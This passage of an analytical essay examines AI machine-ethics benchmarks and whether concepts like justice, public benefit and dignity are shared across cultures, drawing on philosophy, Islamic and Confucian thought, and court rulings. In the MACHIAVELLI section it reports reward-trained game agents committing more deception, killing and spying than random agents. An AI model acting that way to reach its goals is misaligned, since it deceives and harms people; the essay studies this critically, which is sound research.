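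The ETHICS paper already contains most of a value statement, though readers have to go to the appendices to find it. The paper names the three countries, publishes the filtering rules and calls for judgments from more communities. Its title, however, makes it look like the kind of benchmark Ghasemi and Crowley warned about, one that assumes universal agreement.

### How justice became a test question

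Hendrycks and colleagues divided justice into two components, impartiality and desert (what people deserve). For impartiality, workers described how a character usually treats someone, then wrote two reasonable and two unreasonable explanations for treating that person differently. For desert, they wrote two reasonable and two unreasonable claims of the form "X deserves Y because of Z". A model gets credit only if it classifies all four in a set correctly, so random guessing would score about 6%. The best model in the paper scored 59.9% on the normal test and 38.2% on a harder one.

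A desert claim counts as reasonable if an impartial observer could see why an everyday person would make it in typical circumstances. This standard is generous enough to admit conflicting claims. If two nurses are competing for one bonus, "Ana deserves it because she worked the most night shifts" and "Ben deserves it because he treated the most patients" are both reasonable. Someone who thinks rewards should follow effort and someone who thinks they should follow results could agree on both labels and still disagree about who should get the bonus. Agreement on the questions is high partly because answering them doesn't require deciding which claim is stronger. A model can get a perfect score by recognising what people offer as reasons of justice, without having to decide which reason should prevail.

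The choice of components also limits the test. The researchers mention accounts of justice that start from basic entitlements, such as bodily integrity, but leave them to future work.

### How games turn harm into points

Researchers soon also used ETHICS, and with it the judgments of the Mechanical Turk workers and Reddit voters, to restrict what an agent did. *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark made from 25 Infocom text adventures, in which the player types commands and earns points for solving puzzles. The researchers gave an agent an "artificial conscience", a language model trained on the commonsense part of ETHICS. Whenever the model's immorality score for a command passed a threshold, the method subtracted 10 from the agent's estimate of that command's value, which effectively banned it.

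A different group set the standard for grading the agent. Graduate students and computer science undergraduates spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of source code and marking events that were morally relevant under at least one of five frameworks: jurisprudence, duty-based ethics, virtue ethics, ordinary morality and utilitarianism. Each annotation records whether the event is good or bad, whether it affects others or the agent, and its degree from 1 to 3.

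| Degree | Examples of acts that are bad for others |
|---|---|
| 3 | Killing a person, torture |
| 2 | Injury, theft, killing an animal |
| 1 | Lying, trespassing, rudeness, killing a small plant |

Two annotators independently classified 42 scenarios. They agreed every time on the broad category and 95% of the time on the degree. This shows that trained people can apply the scheme consistently, but they could do that with a bad scheme too. For example, among events that are good for the agent, getting into a relationship and having one's life saved both have degree 3, and two annotators can look that up without either believing it.

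The Immorality score adds up the degrees of every bad act toward others in an episode, and good acts do not reduce it. The degrees were meant only to rank acts, with murder usually worse than theft. Adding them treats them as amounts, so two thefts (4 points) count as worse than one murder (3 points), and so do four lies. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that someone might want murder to count 100 times as much as theft.

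This would have reversed one of their comparisons. A conscience trained on the well-being part of ETHICS had an Immorality score of 2.44, worse than the commonsense version's 1.90. For acts of degree 3 alone, however, it scored 0.040 against 0.054. If theft stays at 2 points and degree-3 acts rise to 200, the totals become about 5.1 for the well-being conscience and 5.4 for the commonsense one. Degree-3 acts occurred less than once in fifty episodes, so this is weak evidence about which conscience is better, but it does show that the published order depended on the spacing of the degrees.

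The researchers also divided Immorality by the percentage of the game completed, since players who get further have more occasions to do wrong.

| Player | Immorality | Game completed | Immorality per 1% completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random agent | 2.75 | 0.88% | 3.12 |
| Agent without a conscience | 3.13 | 3.68% | 0.85 |
| Agent with the commonsense conscience | 1.90 | 3.64% | 0.52 |
| Human expert | 14.12 | 100% | 0.14 |

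The human expert scores worst of the four on the first measure and best on the last. The games reward some wrongdoing, and 17.2% of the rewarded actions in the expert solutions count as immoral. Dividing by progress gives a player some credit for what the wrongdoing achieved, which a consequentialist might accept if finishing the game mattered enough. Someone who thinks theft is wrong whatever it achieves would use the first measure.

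Hendrycks and colleagues warn that moral norms differ across cultures and change over time, that their labels are not absolute judgments, and that nobody should use them in deployed systems. The warning is welcome, but it is too general to help a reader find the rule that makes two thefts worse than a murder.

### A white lie and a killing

In 2023, Pan and colleagues released MACHIAVELLI, which extended the approach to 134 text games with more than half a million scenes. The labelling was too large a job for a few students, so Pan and colleagues automated it with language models. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reused the benchmark but describes the labels as the combined annotations of a set of experts. It also mentions discarding records on which crowdworkers disagreed. A reader comparing the two papers could reasonably wonder who judged the scenes.

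The labels cover thirteen kinds of ethical violation, including killing, stealing, spying, broken promises and deception. Mujtaba and colleagues define the total as the number of scenes in which the agent commits a violation. Deception includes white lies, so a white lie adds as much to the total as a killing. Counting each kind of violation in a scene separately would help only a little. A killing would then count twice, because the instructions also mark every killing as physical harm, but an agent that lies to three guards in three scenes would still have a worse total than one that kills a guard and commits no other violation.

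The games make such comparisons likely. When the researchers steered agents toward or away from particular violations, killing and physical harm tended to rise when deception and spying fell, and vice versa. They think this is because the games often offer a milder wrong, such as a lie, as the alternative to a killing. The benchmark's measure of harm to well-being has a similar limitation. It counts the scenes in which the agent makes others worse off, regardless of how many are harmed or how badly.

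Some conclusions hold whatever weights are chosen. In ten of the games, an agent trained only for reward earned 29.7% of the available points, compared with 12.0% for an agent acting at random. On average, it also committed more violations than the random agent in all ten categories that Mujtaba and colleagues tracked, from 30% more spying to 97% more trespassing. It would therefore rank below the random agent on ethics under any set of positive weights. The survey *AI Deception* (2023) reports the same broad pattern from the original study, in which agents trained by reinforcement learning without ethical safeguards were the best at reaching their goals and had the highest rate of unethical behaviour.

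Unfairness was the hardest violation to detect. Annotators had to say whether the player obstructs fairness or treats others "unfairly", for example through discrimination or preferential treatment. A classifier that Mujtaba and colleagues trained on these labels was 67% accurate, while their classifiers for the other attributes all reached at least 86%. They attribute this to a shortage of examples, which is probably part of the reason, but killing was also rare, and its classifier reached 92.5%. Another reason may be that the definition of unfairness relies on the reader already having a theory of fairness, whereas people need no such theory to recognise a killing.

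### A smart grid that names its values

By contrast, the reward functions in the Ethical Smart Grid environment correspond to named considerations, including each agent's comfort, equity of comfort among agents, and avoiding over-consumption. *Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours* (2023) describes the simulation, in which many agents both produce and consume energy. They can draw on a local hydropower plant or trade with a national grid whose energy comes from more polluting sources.

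These names are specific enough for readers to disagree with the values they describe. If one household includes a frail person who needs more heating, equal comfort requires unequal amounts of energy. Someone who thinks fairness means equal shares of energy can see that this environment rewards equal comfort instead. The names are only part of a value statement, because they don't specify how much comfort an agent should give up to avoid over-consumption.

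Few people seem to use the Ethical Smart Grid. Dennis and colleagues wrote in 2026 that, as far as they knew, nobody outside the original teams was using either it or an early fifteen-game version of Jiminy Cricket. The software index Ecosyste.ms lists 20 downloads of the smart grid in a month and no other packages that depend on it. These figures probably understate its use, because the documentation recommends copying the code directly instead. MACHIAVELLI has been used by at least one outside team, Mujtaba's, which treated its labels as adjustable settings and steered agents toward violations as well as away from them, reasoning that someone may need to undo earlier training toward the wrong values.

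### Ground truth in 69 papers

In *Beyond Verdicts*, a survey presented at AAAI 2026, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar looked for such assumptions in evaluations of language models. Between March and July 2025, they searched academic databases for papers from 2020 onward that empirically tested the moral competence of language models. They then followed citations backward and forward until six rounds turned up nothing new. This left 69 papers.

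| What the papers do | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the model's answers with a ground truth | 52 | 75% |
| Check consistency across similar cases or repeated questions | 28 | 41% |
| Use no conceptual framework to organise the cases | 14 | 20% |
| Test whether users can steer the model between moral views | 13 | 19% |
| Assess whether answers are reasonable, without one right answer | 10 | 15% |
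| Let the model act in an interactive setting | 2 | 3% |

Almost all the frameworks in these papers came from Western philosophy and psychology. Exceptions included one paper based on Sanskrit moral tales and another on Chinese culture and norms, both similar to later benchmarks tied to a named tradition. The categories are not perfectly sharp, since Snoswell and colleagues count ten papers that assess reasonableness but later call the question of whether verdicts fall within an acceptable range "still untouched".

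They object to ground truth because reasonable people can disagree about most complex moral problems. "Outside of extreme cases", they argue, there is no single answer to measure against, and combining many people's judgments does not produce one. Different methods of combining them give different results, and the combined judgments may even contradict each other. A small example shows how. Three people each label three statements about a care robot:

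| | The robot promised to stay | Such a promise binds a robot | The robot is bound to stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second person | Yes | No | No |
| Third person | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each person is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion. A benchmark that scored each statement against the majority answer would penalise a model for reasoning correctly.

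A stricter filter can prevent this particular contradiction. Suppose five people, each consistent, judge all three statements, and the benchmark keeps only answers that at least four of them share. If the first two statements pass with a "yes", at most one person rejected each, so at least three people accepted both and therefore accepted the conclusion. At most two people could have rejected the conclusion, which is too few for a "no" to pass. ETHICS also used a four-out-of-five rule for its justice questions, but different workers may have judged different examples, which weakens the protection.

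Snoswell and colleagues propose judging models by whether they are reasonable instead of by ground truth. A reasonable model gives verdicts within an acceptable range, offers adequate reasons, treats similar cases alike, and makes understandable mistakes. This would be better for cases like Hal's, where the designers could accept more than one answer. The designers would still have to decide where the acceptable range ends, and people disagree about that too.

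The survey covers language models, so its percentages don't apply directly to agents trained by reinforcement learning. The two interactive papers, on Jiminy Cricket and MACHIAVELLI, belong partly to both fields. Some of the criticism fits trained agents less well. Snoswell and colleagues complain that nearly every test case comes with its morally relevant details already picked out, but they name Jiminy Cricket as a possible exception because its agents have to find those details in a long stream of game text. The criticism of ground truth applies fully, because labels that mark actions as violations play the same role as an answer key. Reinforcement learning researchers have also generally compared an ethical agent with one that has no ethics, rather than with one built on a rival theory, which Vishwanath and colleagues attribute to a shortage of shared test settings. This comparison is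 a weak test because agents with quite different values could all outperform an amoral one.

### Four things a benchmark has to settle

Dennis and colleagues set out four challenges in building ethics benchmarks for language models and other machines. The first is to say which ability the benchmark tests. A chatbot makes a moral judgment when it calls revenge pornography wrong, but it makes a moral decision only when it refuses a user's request for it. ETHICS tests judgment and Jiminy Cricket tests conduct, and a model that does well on one may not do well on the other. The model used as the conscience in Jiminy Cricket got 63.4% on a hard set of commonsense questions from ETHICS. It cut the agent's Immorality score from 3.13 to 1.90, while a conscience with access to the game's own labels cut it to 0.13.

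Next, designers have to say how people will use the output. In the case of Hal and Carla, the machine only advises, and Hal decides whether to break in. A robot that could break in on its own might need a different answer, since what is right for a person may not be right for a machine in the same circumstances.

The third challenge is to decide which features of a situation should count and whether the machine must explain its choice in terms of them. Existing systems vary widely in the features they use. One treats a robot's readiness for work, which affects how often it recharges, as an ethical principle. Dennis and colleagues want machines to give reasons, partly because a person can then disagree with a choice and still see that the machine made it competently. They concede that giving reasons may be hard for systems that follow something like the laws of war, under which cultural sites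 are protected without reference to an underlying moral value.

The last challenge is that many problems have no accepted right answer. A benchmark could meet this challenge by allowing a range of outcomes and still fail to meet the others. For example, it might list three acceptable answers to Hal's problem without specifying whether the system being tested would advise on the burglary or commit it.

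### When agreement is a good filter

ETHICS leaves out dilemmas for a good reason, which is to test whether models have grasped the basics. For a household robot that may have to catch a falling child, it makes sense to test those basics and drop cases that divide people, such as mercy killing. A low score is then informative on almost any moral view, because a system that fails such questions lacks knowledge that consequentialists, Kantians and most religious traditions all expect it to have.

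ETHICS labels "I broke into a building" as wrong and sets aside unusual circumstances, such as a firefighter's rescue. This makes a high score less informative, because a model could learn that label perfectly and still give Hal no useful advice. The Moral Machine experiment, a worldwide online survey about driverless cars, collected the kind of disagreement that ETHICS removed.

Filtering with small panels is also less reliable than it looks. If a population splits 60 to 40 on a question and five randomly chosen people answer it independently, at least four of them will give the same answer about 42% of the time. A filter that requires only that four of the five agree with each other will therefore pass about 42% of such disputed questions as clear-cut. In about a fifth of those, the "correct" answer will be the minority's. Hendrycks and colleagues put their normal test set through a further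 round of checking, which should catch some of these. The 95% rule for Reddit posts is much stricter, but Reddit voters are not a random sample of any wider population.

The discarded examples would also be worth publishing. If a filter removes 5% of the examples people write, the remaining judgments are probably common among people like the raters, but if it removes half, the same final dataset would overstate how much those people agree. Hendrycks and colleagues did release a separate set of about 1,000 Reddit cases on which voters had split roughly evenly, and tested whether models were less certain about these than about clear cases. On a scale where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation, three models scored 56%, 58% and 69%. Those models date from 2020 and are far weaker than current ones, but the test is still a good idea because a system that acts for people needs to detect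 when they disagree.

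## Do public benefit, justice and dignity mean the same thing everywhere?

Two people who disagree about whether a policy is just may share an idea of justice but differ over what it requires, or they may use the word for different ideas. If they share the idea, a benchmark score for justice will favor one side's view of what it requires, and the other side can dispute it. If they don't, one of them will misread the score as measuring their own idea of justice. When Ghasemi and Crowley write that public benefit, justice and dignity have "culturally specific interpretations", they imply that cultures share these ideas and interpret them differently.

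### A shared concept and rival conceptions

The philosopher John Rawls separated the concept of justice from conceptions of it. As Brun (2022) explains in *Re-engineering contested concepts*, Rawls's concept is roughly that institutions are just when they make no arbitrary distinctions between people in assigning basic rights and duties, and when their rules strike a proper balance between competing claims to the benefits of social life. A conception specifies which distinctions are arbitrary and which balance is proper. Someone who thinks pay should depend on effort and someone who thinks it should depend on need can share Rawls's concept, so they really contradict each other when one calls a wage just and the other calls it unjust.

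The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin used the same distinction to explain what some instructions mean. A father who tells his children to treat other people fairly probably has a few examples in mind, but he doesn't mean only those. If a daughter later convinces him that one of his examples was unfair, he can admit he misjudged what his instruction required. He gave his children the concept of fairness and left them to work out the best conception of it. A benchmark's description may likewise name only a concept, but its scores always depend on a particular conception of it.

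Brun doubts that rival definitions of a concept always share a core. Some of Rawls's critics rejected his definition of justice because the word traditionally meant giving each person their due. Philosophers even disagree about whether freedom takes the form of a person being simply free, free from some obstacle, or free from an obstacle to do some particular thing. A proposed core can also be so general that it covers several neighbouring ideas and therefore hides a misunderstanding.

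Brun suggests that rival theorists don't need a shared definition to be arguing about the same thing. Two theorists of democracy might begin by agreeing that Sweden is a democracy and North Korea is not, and end with definitions that have little in common. Because they started from the same examples, each can still see the other's definition as a rival to their own. This test is also easier to apply across languages, since it requires shared examples rather than exact translations. If people from two traditions both condemn a judge who takes bribes, and each treats the other's arguments about harder cases as objections to answer, they are probably arguing about the same thing.

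### Why some disputes do not end

The Legal Theory Lexicon (2004) points out that Rawls's distinction allows that everyone may eventually agree on the best conception. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, argued that for some ideas no amount of reasonable argument will settle which conception is best. He imagined a championship in a game like skittles, with no points and no judges, where "the champions" means the team that plays best. One team relies on speed, another on direction, another on spin. Each has supporters who can give good reasons for preferring its style, and no general rule ranks the styles. A brilliant display of fast bowling might rationally win over a wavering supporter of another team, while that team's other supporters could see why it was persuasive without changing sides.

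Gallie thought that art, democracy and social justice are similar kinds of concept. Each expresses approval of an achievement with several parts, which people can rank differently by importance, and new circumstances can change what counts as achieving it. People who use such a word in one way also know that others contest that use.

These conditions fit justice and dignity well, but they would also fit a confusion in which people use one word for two different things. Fast bowling and straight bowling, for example, might be two different sports, in which case their supporters would have nothing to argue about. To exclude such cases, Gallie added two conditions. All sides must trace their use of the concept to an exemplar whose authority they accept, such as an original team that everyone agrees played the game as it should be played. It must also be plausible that competition between the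 sides helps preserve or develop what the exemplar achieved.

Gallie's requirement that people who dispute a concept share an exemplar is hard to meet across cultures. Christians who disagree about how to live a Christian life look back to the same texts, but Aristotle and Mencius had no common model of a just ruler. Gallie allowed that the exemplar for democracy might be several independent traditions of revolt and reform if they were similar enough, but he didn't say how similar they had to be. His theory therefore explains disputes within a tradition better than disputes between traditions. Dignity may be an exception, because courts in many countries now refer to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

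Gallie hoped that people who recognised a concept as essentially contested would take their opponents more seriously, as a lasting source of useful criticism. He also saw a danger that someone who lost hope of persuading opponents might decide to get rid of them instead. Benchmark designers face a milder version of this trade-off. If they describe their standard of justice as one of several contested views, critics may offer better objections, but a company whose system scores badly also gains an excuse to ignore the result.

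### Thick and thin morality

The political theorist Michael Walzer believes that societies agree on morality in outline but differ in the detail. *Thick and Thin* (Walzer, 2019; first published in 1994) contrasts the "thick" morality of a particular society, which is full of its history and institutions, with a "thin" morality that people recognise in one another across societies. According to Law & Liberty's *Defending Liberalism through Thick and Thin*, the thin part includes objections to tyranny, brutality and the oppression of the poor. Walzer thinks thin morality consists of features that recur in many thick moralities, rather than a minimum that societies began with and then added to.

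In the chapter *Maximalism and The Social Critic*, Walzer recalls that the kings of ancient Egypt, Babylonia and Assyria promised in their earliest inscriptions to see justice done, sustain the poor and protect widows and orphans. He imagines an Egyptian scribe who lists the injustices that the pharaoh tolerates. A bolder scribe might argue that royal charity will never end poverty and that Egypt needs to divide up the land. A modern reader can follow both complaints, but whether anyone may divide the land depends on what Egyptians believe about it, including whether the gods gave it to them and for what purpose. Walzer concludes that societies have to settle most disputes about distribution from within, though outsiders can make suggestions.

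Walzer expects people to disagree about what their tradition means, even when they grew up with the same books, laws and festivals. Appealing to abstract theory doesn't end the argument, because philosophers disagree about which theory is best. On his view, thin agreement across cultures could support a test of whether an agent helps a tyrant or beats a prisoner, but it would not determine how the agent should divide farmland among families.

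### Public benefit

Suppose an agent runs a village fund for home repairs and can follow one of three policies. The table shows how much each household would benefit, on a scale we assume everyone accepts.

| Policy | First household | Second household | Third household | Sum | Worst-off household | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 | 1 | **19** | 1 | 80 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | **5** | 125 |
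| C | 7 | 6 | 3 | 16 | 3 | **126** |

All three policies are on the Pareto front, since moving from any one of them to another makes at least one household worse off. A has the highest sum, B has the highest benefit for the worst-off household, and C has the highest product. The product depends on proportional gains, so raising one household from 1 to 2 counts as much as raising another from 5 to 10. It also depends on where the scale starts. If the designers had set zero one point higher, every benefit in the table would be one point lower, and the products would be 0 for A, 64 for B and 60 for C. B would then have the highest product, although nothing about the houses had changed. The rankings by sum and by worst-off household would stay the same.

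Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, defined the interest of a community as the sum of its members' interests. By that definition, A brings the greatest public benefit, even though the third household gets almost nothing. Later utilitarians also added up benefits but disagreed about what counts as a benefit. John Stuart Mill thought some pleasures were better in kind than others, while many economists count satisfied preferences. All of them could accept adding up the households' benefits, as the "sum" column does, but reject the numbers in that column.

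In the tradition that runs from Aristotle through Thomas Aquinas, the common good is something people have together, such as peace or an honest court, so a table of private benefits leaves it out. Repairing the village well might do more for the common good than any of the three policies. If A made the third household's members too bitter to help their neighbours at harvest, the common good would suffer in a way that the 19 doesn't reflect. Thinkers in this tradition disagree, for instance, over whether the common good is valuable in itself or only because it helps individuals flourish.

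Islamic jurists speak of *maslaha*, usually translated as benefit or public interest, and connect it with the *maqasid*, the purposes of the law that Ghasemi and Crowley mention. Al-Ghazali, a jurist and theologian who died in 1111, explained *maslaha* as protecting five things: religion, life, intellect, lineage and property. He also divided interests into necessities, needs and improvements. Stopping the third household's roof from collapsing would be a necessity, and a new porch for the first household would be an improvement. The village table scores both on one scale, so a jurist who wanted to put necessities first could not use it to tell which policy does that.

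Al-Ghazali discussed cases that resemble the trolley problem. He forbade passengers on a sinking ship to save themselves by throwing one person overboard, even if all of them would otherwise drown. He allowed a Muslim army to shoot at enemies sheltering behind Muslim captives, but only if holding fire would certainly lead to the destruction of the whole Muslim community, including the captives. Killing would lead to fewer deaths in both cases, but al-Ghazali distinguished them partly because the people on the ship are a limited group, whereas the army is defending the whole community.

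Other jurists disagreed with him and with each other about how much *maslaha* can justify. Najm al-Din al-Tufi, who died in 1316, argued that in dealings between people the public interest should prevail even over a specific text. Most jurists rejected this and appealed to *maslaha* mainly where the texts gave no ruling. So an agent that followed al-Tufi and one that followed his critics could both be described as serving *maslaha* and still act differently.

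Bentham, Aquinas and al-Ghazali would all have condemned a ruler who emptied the village fund to build himself a palace. Their ideas of public benefit therefore pass Brun's test of sharing clear cases, but "public benefit" also looks like one of the broad labels he warns about. It can refer to a total of private gains or to a peace that everyone shares. These are different kinds of thing, and people who want one may not accept more of the other as a substitute.

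### Justice

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on justice, people apply the word to individual actions, laws, policies and whole social structures. They also appeal to different grounds, including equality, desert, need and fair procedure. The village table has enough information to apply only equality of benefit, which favours B. To judge by need, the agent would have to know how the households lived before the repairs. To judge by desert, it would have to know who had paid into the fund or done the building work, and A might be just if the first household had done most of the work. If justice means fair procedure, any of the three policies could be just, provided the villagers chose it by a fair vote. A benchmark that calculates justice from final benefits alone therefore excludes desert and procedure.

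Gallie thought that people in his time used "social justice" in only two main ways. In the first, based on merit, people get the reward they have earned. In the second, based on cooperation, everyone who contributes gets what they need for a worthwhile life. He labelled these liberal and socialist but thought that any serious morality contained both. His example was a pair of parables from the Gospel of Matthew. In the parable of the talents, a master rewards the servants who invested his money and punishes the one who buried it. In the parable of the vineyard, an owner pays the same wage to men who worked all day and men who worked for an hour. Since both parables are Christian, a reader who knew that a benchmark used a Christian standard of justice still would not know whether A or B should score higher.

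Rawls tried to derive principles of justice from a fair procedure. In his thought experiment, the original position, people choose principles for their society without knowing who they will be in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* describes their choice as the conception of justice best suited to a certain social role, rather than an objectively correct one. Rawls argued that they would protect the worst-off. The economist John Harsanyi, who had proposed a similar thought experiment earlier, argued that they should assume an equal chance of being anyone and choose the highest average. In the village, the averages are about 6.3 for A, 5 for B and 5.3 for C, so Harsanyi's reasoning leads to A, while Rawls's concern for the worst-off leads to B. Brun notes that Rawls meant his theory for the basic structure of a society. Applying it to a repair fund stretches it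 considerably.

Two early Confucian thinkers, Mencius and Xunzi, wrote about distribution in China more than two thousand years ago. Neither had an exact word for "justice". The closest is *yi*, often translated as rightness. Mencius told rulers to make sure every family had a steady livelihood, with enough to support parents and children and to survive a bad harvest. He argued that people without one lose their moral bearings, and that a ruler who lets this happen and then punishes them for their crimes is trapping them. He praised King Wen, a model ruler from the past, for attending first to widowers, widows, childless old people and orphans, who had no family to turn to.

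Xunzi argued that people want more than there is, so without limits they fight, and fighting makes everyone poor. He credited the ancient kings with solving this by establishing ritual and social divisions, which gave people different roles and shares. He thought equal rank would bring the fighting back, because there would not be enough of what everyone wanted. But he said that the descendants of nobles should become commoners if they failed to live by ritual and *yi*, and that commoners who cultivated themselves should rise to high office. He also wanted the government to feed and clothe disabled people and give them work that suited their abilities.

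Mencius and Xunzi would have understood most of the modern argument between merit and need, though they differed in emphasis. Both start by asking what a ruler must do to produce a harmonious society of good people, whereas Rawls starts by asking how to balance the claims that individuals make on one another. Neither Mencius's view nor Xunzi's can be reduced to a column of the village table. Mencius might object to A if the third household consisted of orphans, but his concern for the destitute doesn't imply always choosing by the lowest number. Xunzi would first want to know what roles the households played in the village.

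### Dignity

Of the three terms, dignity seems the most likely to have two different meanings. McCrudden (2008), in *Human Dignity and Judicial Interpretation of Human Rights*, traces it to the Roman *dignitas*, which mostly meant status. It came with public office, and institutions and the state could have it too. Cicero sometimes used the word more broadly, for the worth that sets all humans above animals. Medieval Christians explained that worth by saying that God made people in his image, and Renaissance writers connected it with reason and the freedom to choose. A Roman who said that a consul had more dignity than a farmer might therefore not be contradicting a modern lawyer who says that both have equal dignity.

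But the two meanings share a history. In 1789 the French Declaration of the Rights of Man and of the Citizen made all citizens equally eligible for public "dignities", which had been aristocratic privileges. Equal dignity can therefore mean that everyone now holds a high rank. The older sense survives in international law, where judges speak of the dignity of states and ambassadors.

Immanuel Kant wrote that an equivalent can replace anything that has a price, but nothing can replace a thing that has dignity. McCrudden reports that Kant's meaning is notoriously disputed, and that people now associate him with two ideas: treating individuals as ends and never merely as means, and respecting their autonomy, or ability to choose their own path. The German Constitutional Court reasoned similarly in 2006, when it struck down a law allowing the armed forces to shoot down a hijacked airliner to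 save people on the ground. The court held that the state would be treating the innocent passengers as mere objects. MoralityGym's Utility chain, which starts by minimising the number of humans harmed, would favour shooting whenever it reduced the death toll.

Mencius also distinguished rank from worth by contrasting the honours that people give, such as the title of duke, with those that come from Heaven, such as benevolence and loyalty. He said that everyone has something honourable within themselves. Modern scholars disagree about whether Confucian dignity is inborn, because everyone starts with the beginnings of goodness, or earned by developing them. Xunzi is hard to fit into the inborn version because he thought that human nature was bad. The Cairo Declaration on Human Rights in Islam, one of the documents in McCrudden's survey, similarly states that all people are equal in basic dignity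 but also that true religion enhances dignity.

McCrudden finds a minimum core in how lawyers and courts use the word "dignity": every human being has intrinsic worth, other people must respect that worth, and the state exists for the individual. He finds no common conception beyond this core, and the rulings he collects differ on some basic questions.

| Question | One answer | A different answer |
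|---|---|---|
| Does dignity protect a person's choices? | Yes: US Supreme Court justices cited it in support of a woman's right to decide on abortion | Not always: France's highest administrative court let a town ban "dwarf-throwing", though the man being thrown wanted the work |
| Must the state provide for people's needs? | Yes: India's Supreme Court counted food, clothing and shelter as part of living with dignity | Not necessarily: Canada's Chief Justice found that low benefits tied to work schemes promoted young people's dignity by encouraging self-sufficiency |
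| Can other values outweigh dignity? | No: German courts treat it as absolute | Yes: France's Constitutional Council has balanced it against women's freedom |

Judges within a single country also disagree about dignity, and a judge's own opinions can conflict. In South Africa, two judges who had relied strongly on autonomy in gay rights cases later wrote that sex workers diminish their own dignity by selling sex. The same court unanimously abolished the death penalty in 1995, but its judges gave different reasons. Its president, Arthur Chaskalson, opposed treating murderers as objects and killing them as an example to others. Justice Yvonne Mokgoro linked dignity with *ubuntu*, an African ideal of humaneness that stresses solidarity, compassion and conciliation. This resembles Walzer's account, in which different thick moralities support the same thin prohibition.

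The American legal scholar Paolo Carozza (2008) thinks McCrudden underrates the core. In his reply to McCrudden's paper, which shares its main title, *Human Dignity and Judicial Interpretation of Human Rights*, he points out that the core already rules out torture, disappearances and killings by the state, which are a daily danger in many countries. He also argues that a single principle can have several valid applications. Driving on the left and driving on the right, for example, are both good ways to keep roads safe. This argument works for some of the rulings, such as those that set different minimum levels of welfare in rich and poor countries. It works less well when one court forbids something in the name of dignity and another court protects the same thing in the name of dignity, and Carozza accepts that some of the rulings are incompatible.

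Many of McCrudden's cases concern abortion, assisted dying, hate speech and pornography, and easy questions seldom reach a constitutional court. His survey therefore probably makes people look more divided about dignity than they are. The ETHICS dataset has the opposite bias, because its creators discarded examples on which their workers disagreed.

### When dignity rules out a policy

Now suppose that policy C requires the agent to post a list of each household's needs on the door of the village hall, including who is ill, who is in debt and who has no working toilet. According to McCrudden, courts sometimes treat dignity as freedom from humiliation, and restrict the publication of information that would expose a person to public scorn. On that reading, C is unacceptable if the list would humiliate the third household, however much the repairs help. Mencius similarly wrote that even a beggar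 who will die without a bowl of food will not accept it from someone who has trampled on it.

Other courts connect dignity with having one's basic needs met. Suppose a household needs a benefit of at least 3 to have a sound roof. Then policy C respects everyone's dignity in this sense, even though the list on the door is unpleasant. Policy A violates the third household's dignity because it leaves that household with a benefit of 1.

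| Reading of dignity | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom from humiliation | Allowed | Allowed | Ruled out |
| Basic needs met | Ruled out | Allowed | Allowed |

The two readings of dignity also change which policy wins. If dignity excludes C, B wins under the product rule instead, while A still has the highest sum. If dignity excludes A, C has the highest sum, by 16 to 15, and still wins under the product rule. B wins under the worst-off rule either way. Someone who knew only that the agent "maximises total benefit while respecting dignity" could not predict whether it would follow A or C.

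The villagers could try to solve the problem by agreeing to the list. If dignity means autonomy, their consent may be enough. But the German Constitutional Court has held that dignity belongs to humanity as well as to the individual, so a person cannot simply give it up. On that view, the list might remain unacceptable even if all three households signed it.

Views of dignity differ even within Europe, so knowing where the village is would not settle the question either. McCrudden's survey includes European judges who connect dignity with freedom from humiliation, an Italian court that connected it with decent housing, and a German court that connected it with a minimum income. A benchmark based on "the European view of dignity" would still need a rule on whether the agent may post the list.

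## How much do people across cultures agree, and can a benchmark rely on it?

Researchers have used field reports, online games and questionnaires to study how far people agree on ordinary morality, not just on the hard cases that reach the courts. They have found wide agreement on general norms, but people differ in how they rank those norms and apply them to particular actions, which are what a benchmark has to score.

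### Seven values in 60 societies

Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, tested a theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. The theory predicts that people everywhere approve of seven kinds of behaviour, from helping family to respecting property. They studied a sample of 60 societies from six regions of the world, using an archive of ethnographies, which are descriptions of societies by people who have lived in them. For each society, the archive holds at least 1,200 pages, and at least one trained ethnographer had stayed there for more than a year.

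Coders read 3,460 paragraphs and recorded whether people in each society considered the seven behaviours good or bad. In 961 of the 962 cases they recorded, people considered the behaviour good. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who sometimes admired open theft because it showed that the thief was not afraid. Seven other paragraphs described the Chuuk as respecting property.

| Behaviour | Paragraphs showing approval | Societies where coders found approval |
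|---|---|---|
| Respecting property | 218 | 90% |
| Helping family | 214 | 78% |
| Helping one's group | 127 | 73% |
| Returning favours and injuries | 151 | 72% |
| Respecting superiors | 133 | 58% |
| Being brave | 101 | 53% |
| Dividing disputed resources | 17 | 15% |

The percentages are probably too low, because the ethnographers had not set out to record these seven values, and societies with more paragraphs in the archive tended to show more of them. But the coding rules were lenient, counting even a mention of "property rights" or "family loyalty" as approval. Two of the three coders also co-wrote the study, although the third did not know the hypothesis, and no coder marked a paragraph as approving when another marked it as disapproving.

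The evidence is weakest for the last row, which Curry and colleagues call fairness and which comes closest to justice. Their initial coding of fairness matched the independent coder's at only 0.14, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, because the independent coder had included sharing in general. Their definition also covers rival conceptions of justice. It includes dividing the results of joint work equally, impartially or according to effort, so a village that gives every hunter the same share and a village that gives the best hunter the most would count as agreeing. The property row has a similar problem. Curry and colleagues note that societies differed over who could own what, and that some allowed people to own each other, so a slaveholder and an abolitionist could both count as respecting property.

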